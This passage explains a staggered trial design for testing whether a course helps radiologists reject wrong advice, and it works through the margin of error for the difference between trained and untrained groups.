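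Such a short test is better for judging the course than for licensing individuals. A department with 20 radiologists could train ten in the first month, test everyone, and then train the other ten. Each group would judge 100 pieces of wrong advice. If the untrained group rejected 40% of them and the trained group rejected 65%, the 25-point difference would have a margin of error of at least 13 points either way, and somewhat more because each radiologist contributes ten answers. That is still precise enough to show that a course this effective had worked, and the department would have to train all 20 anyway.
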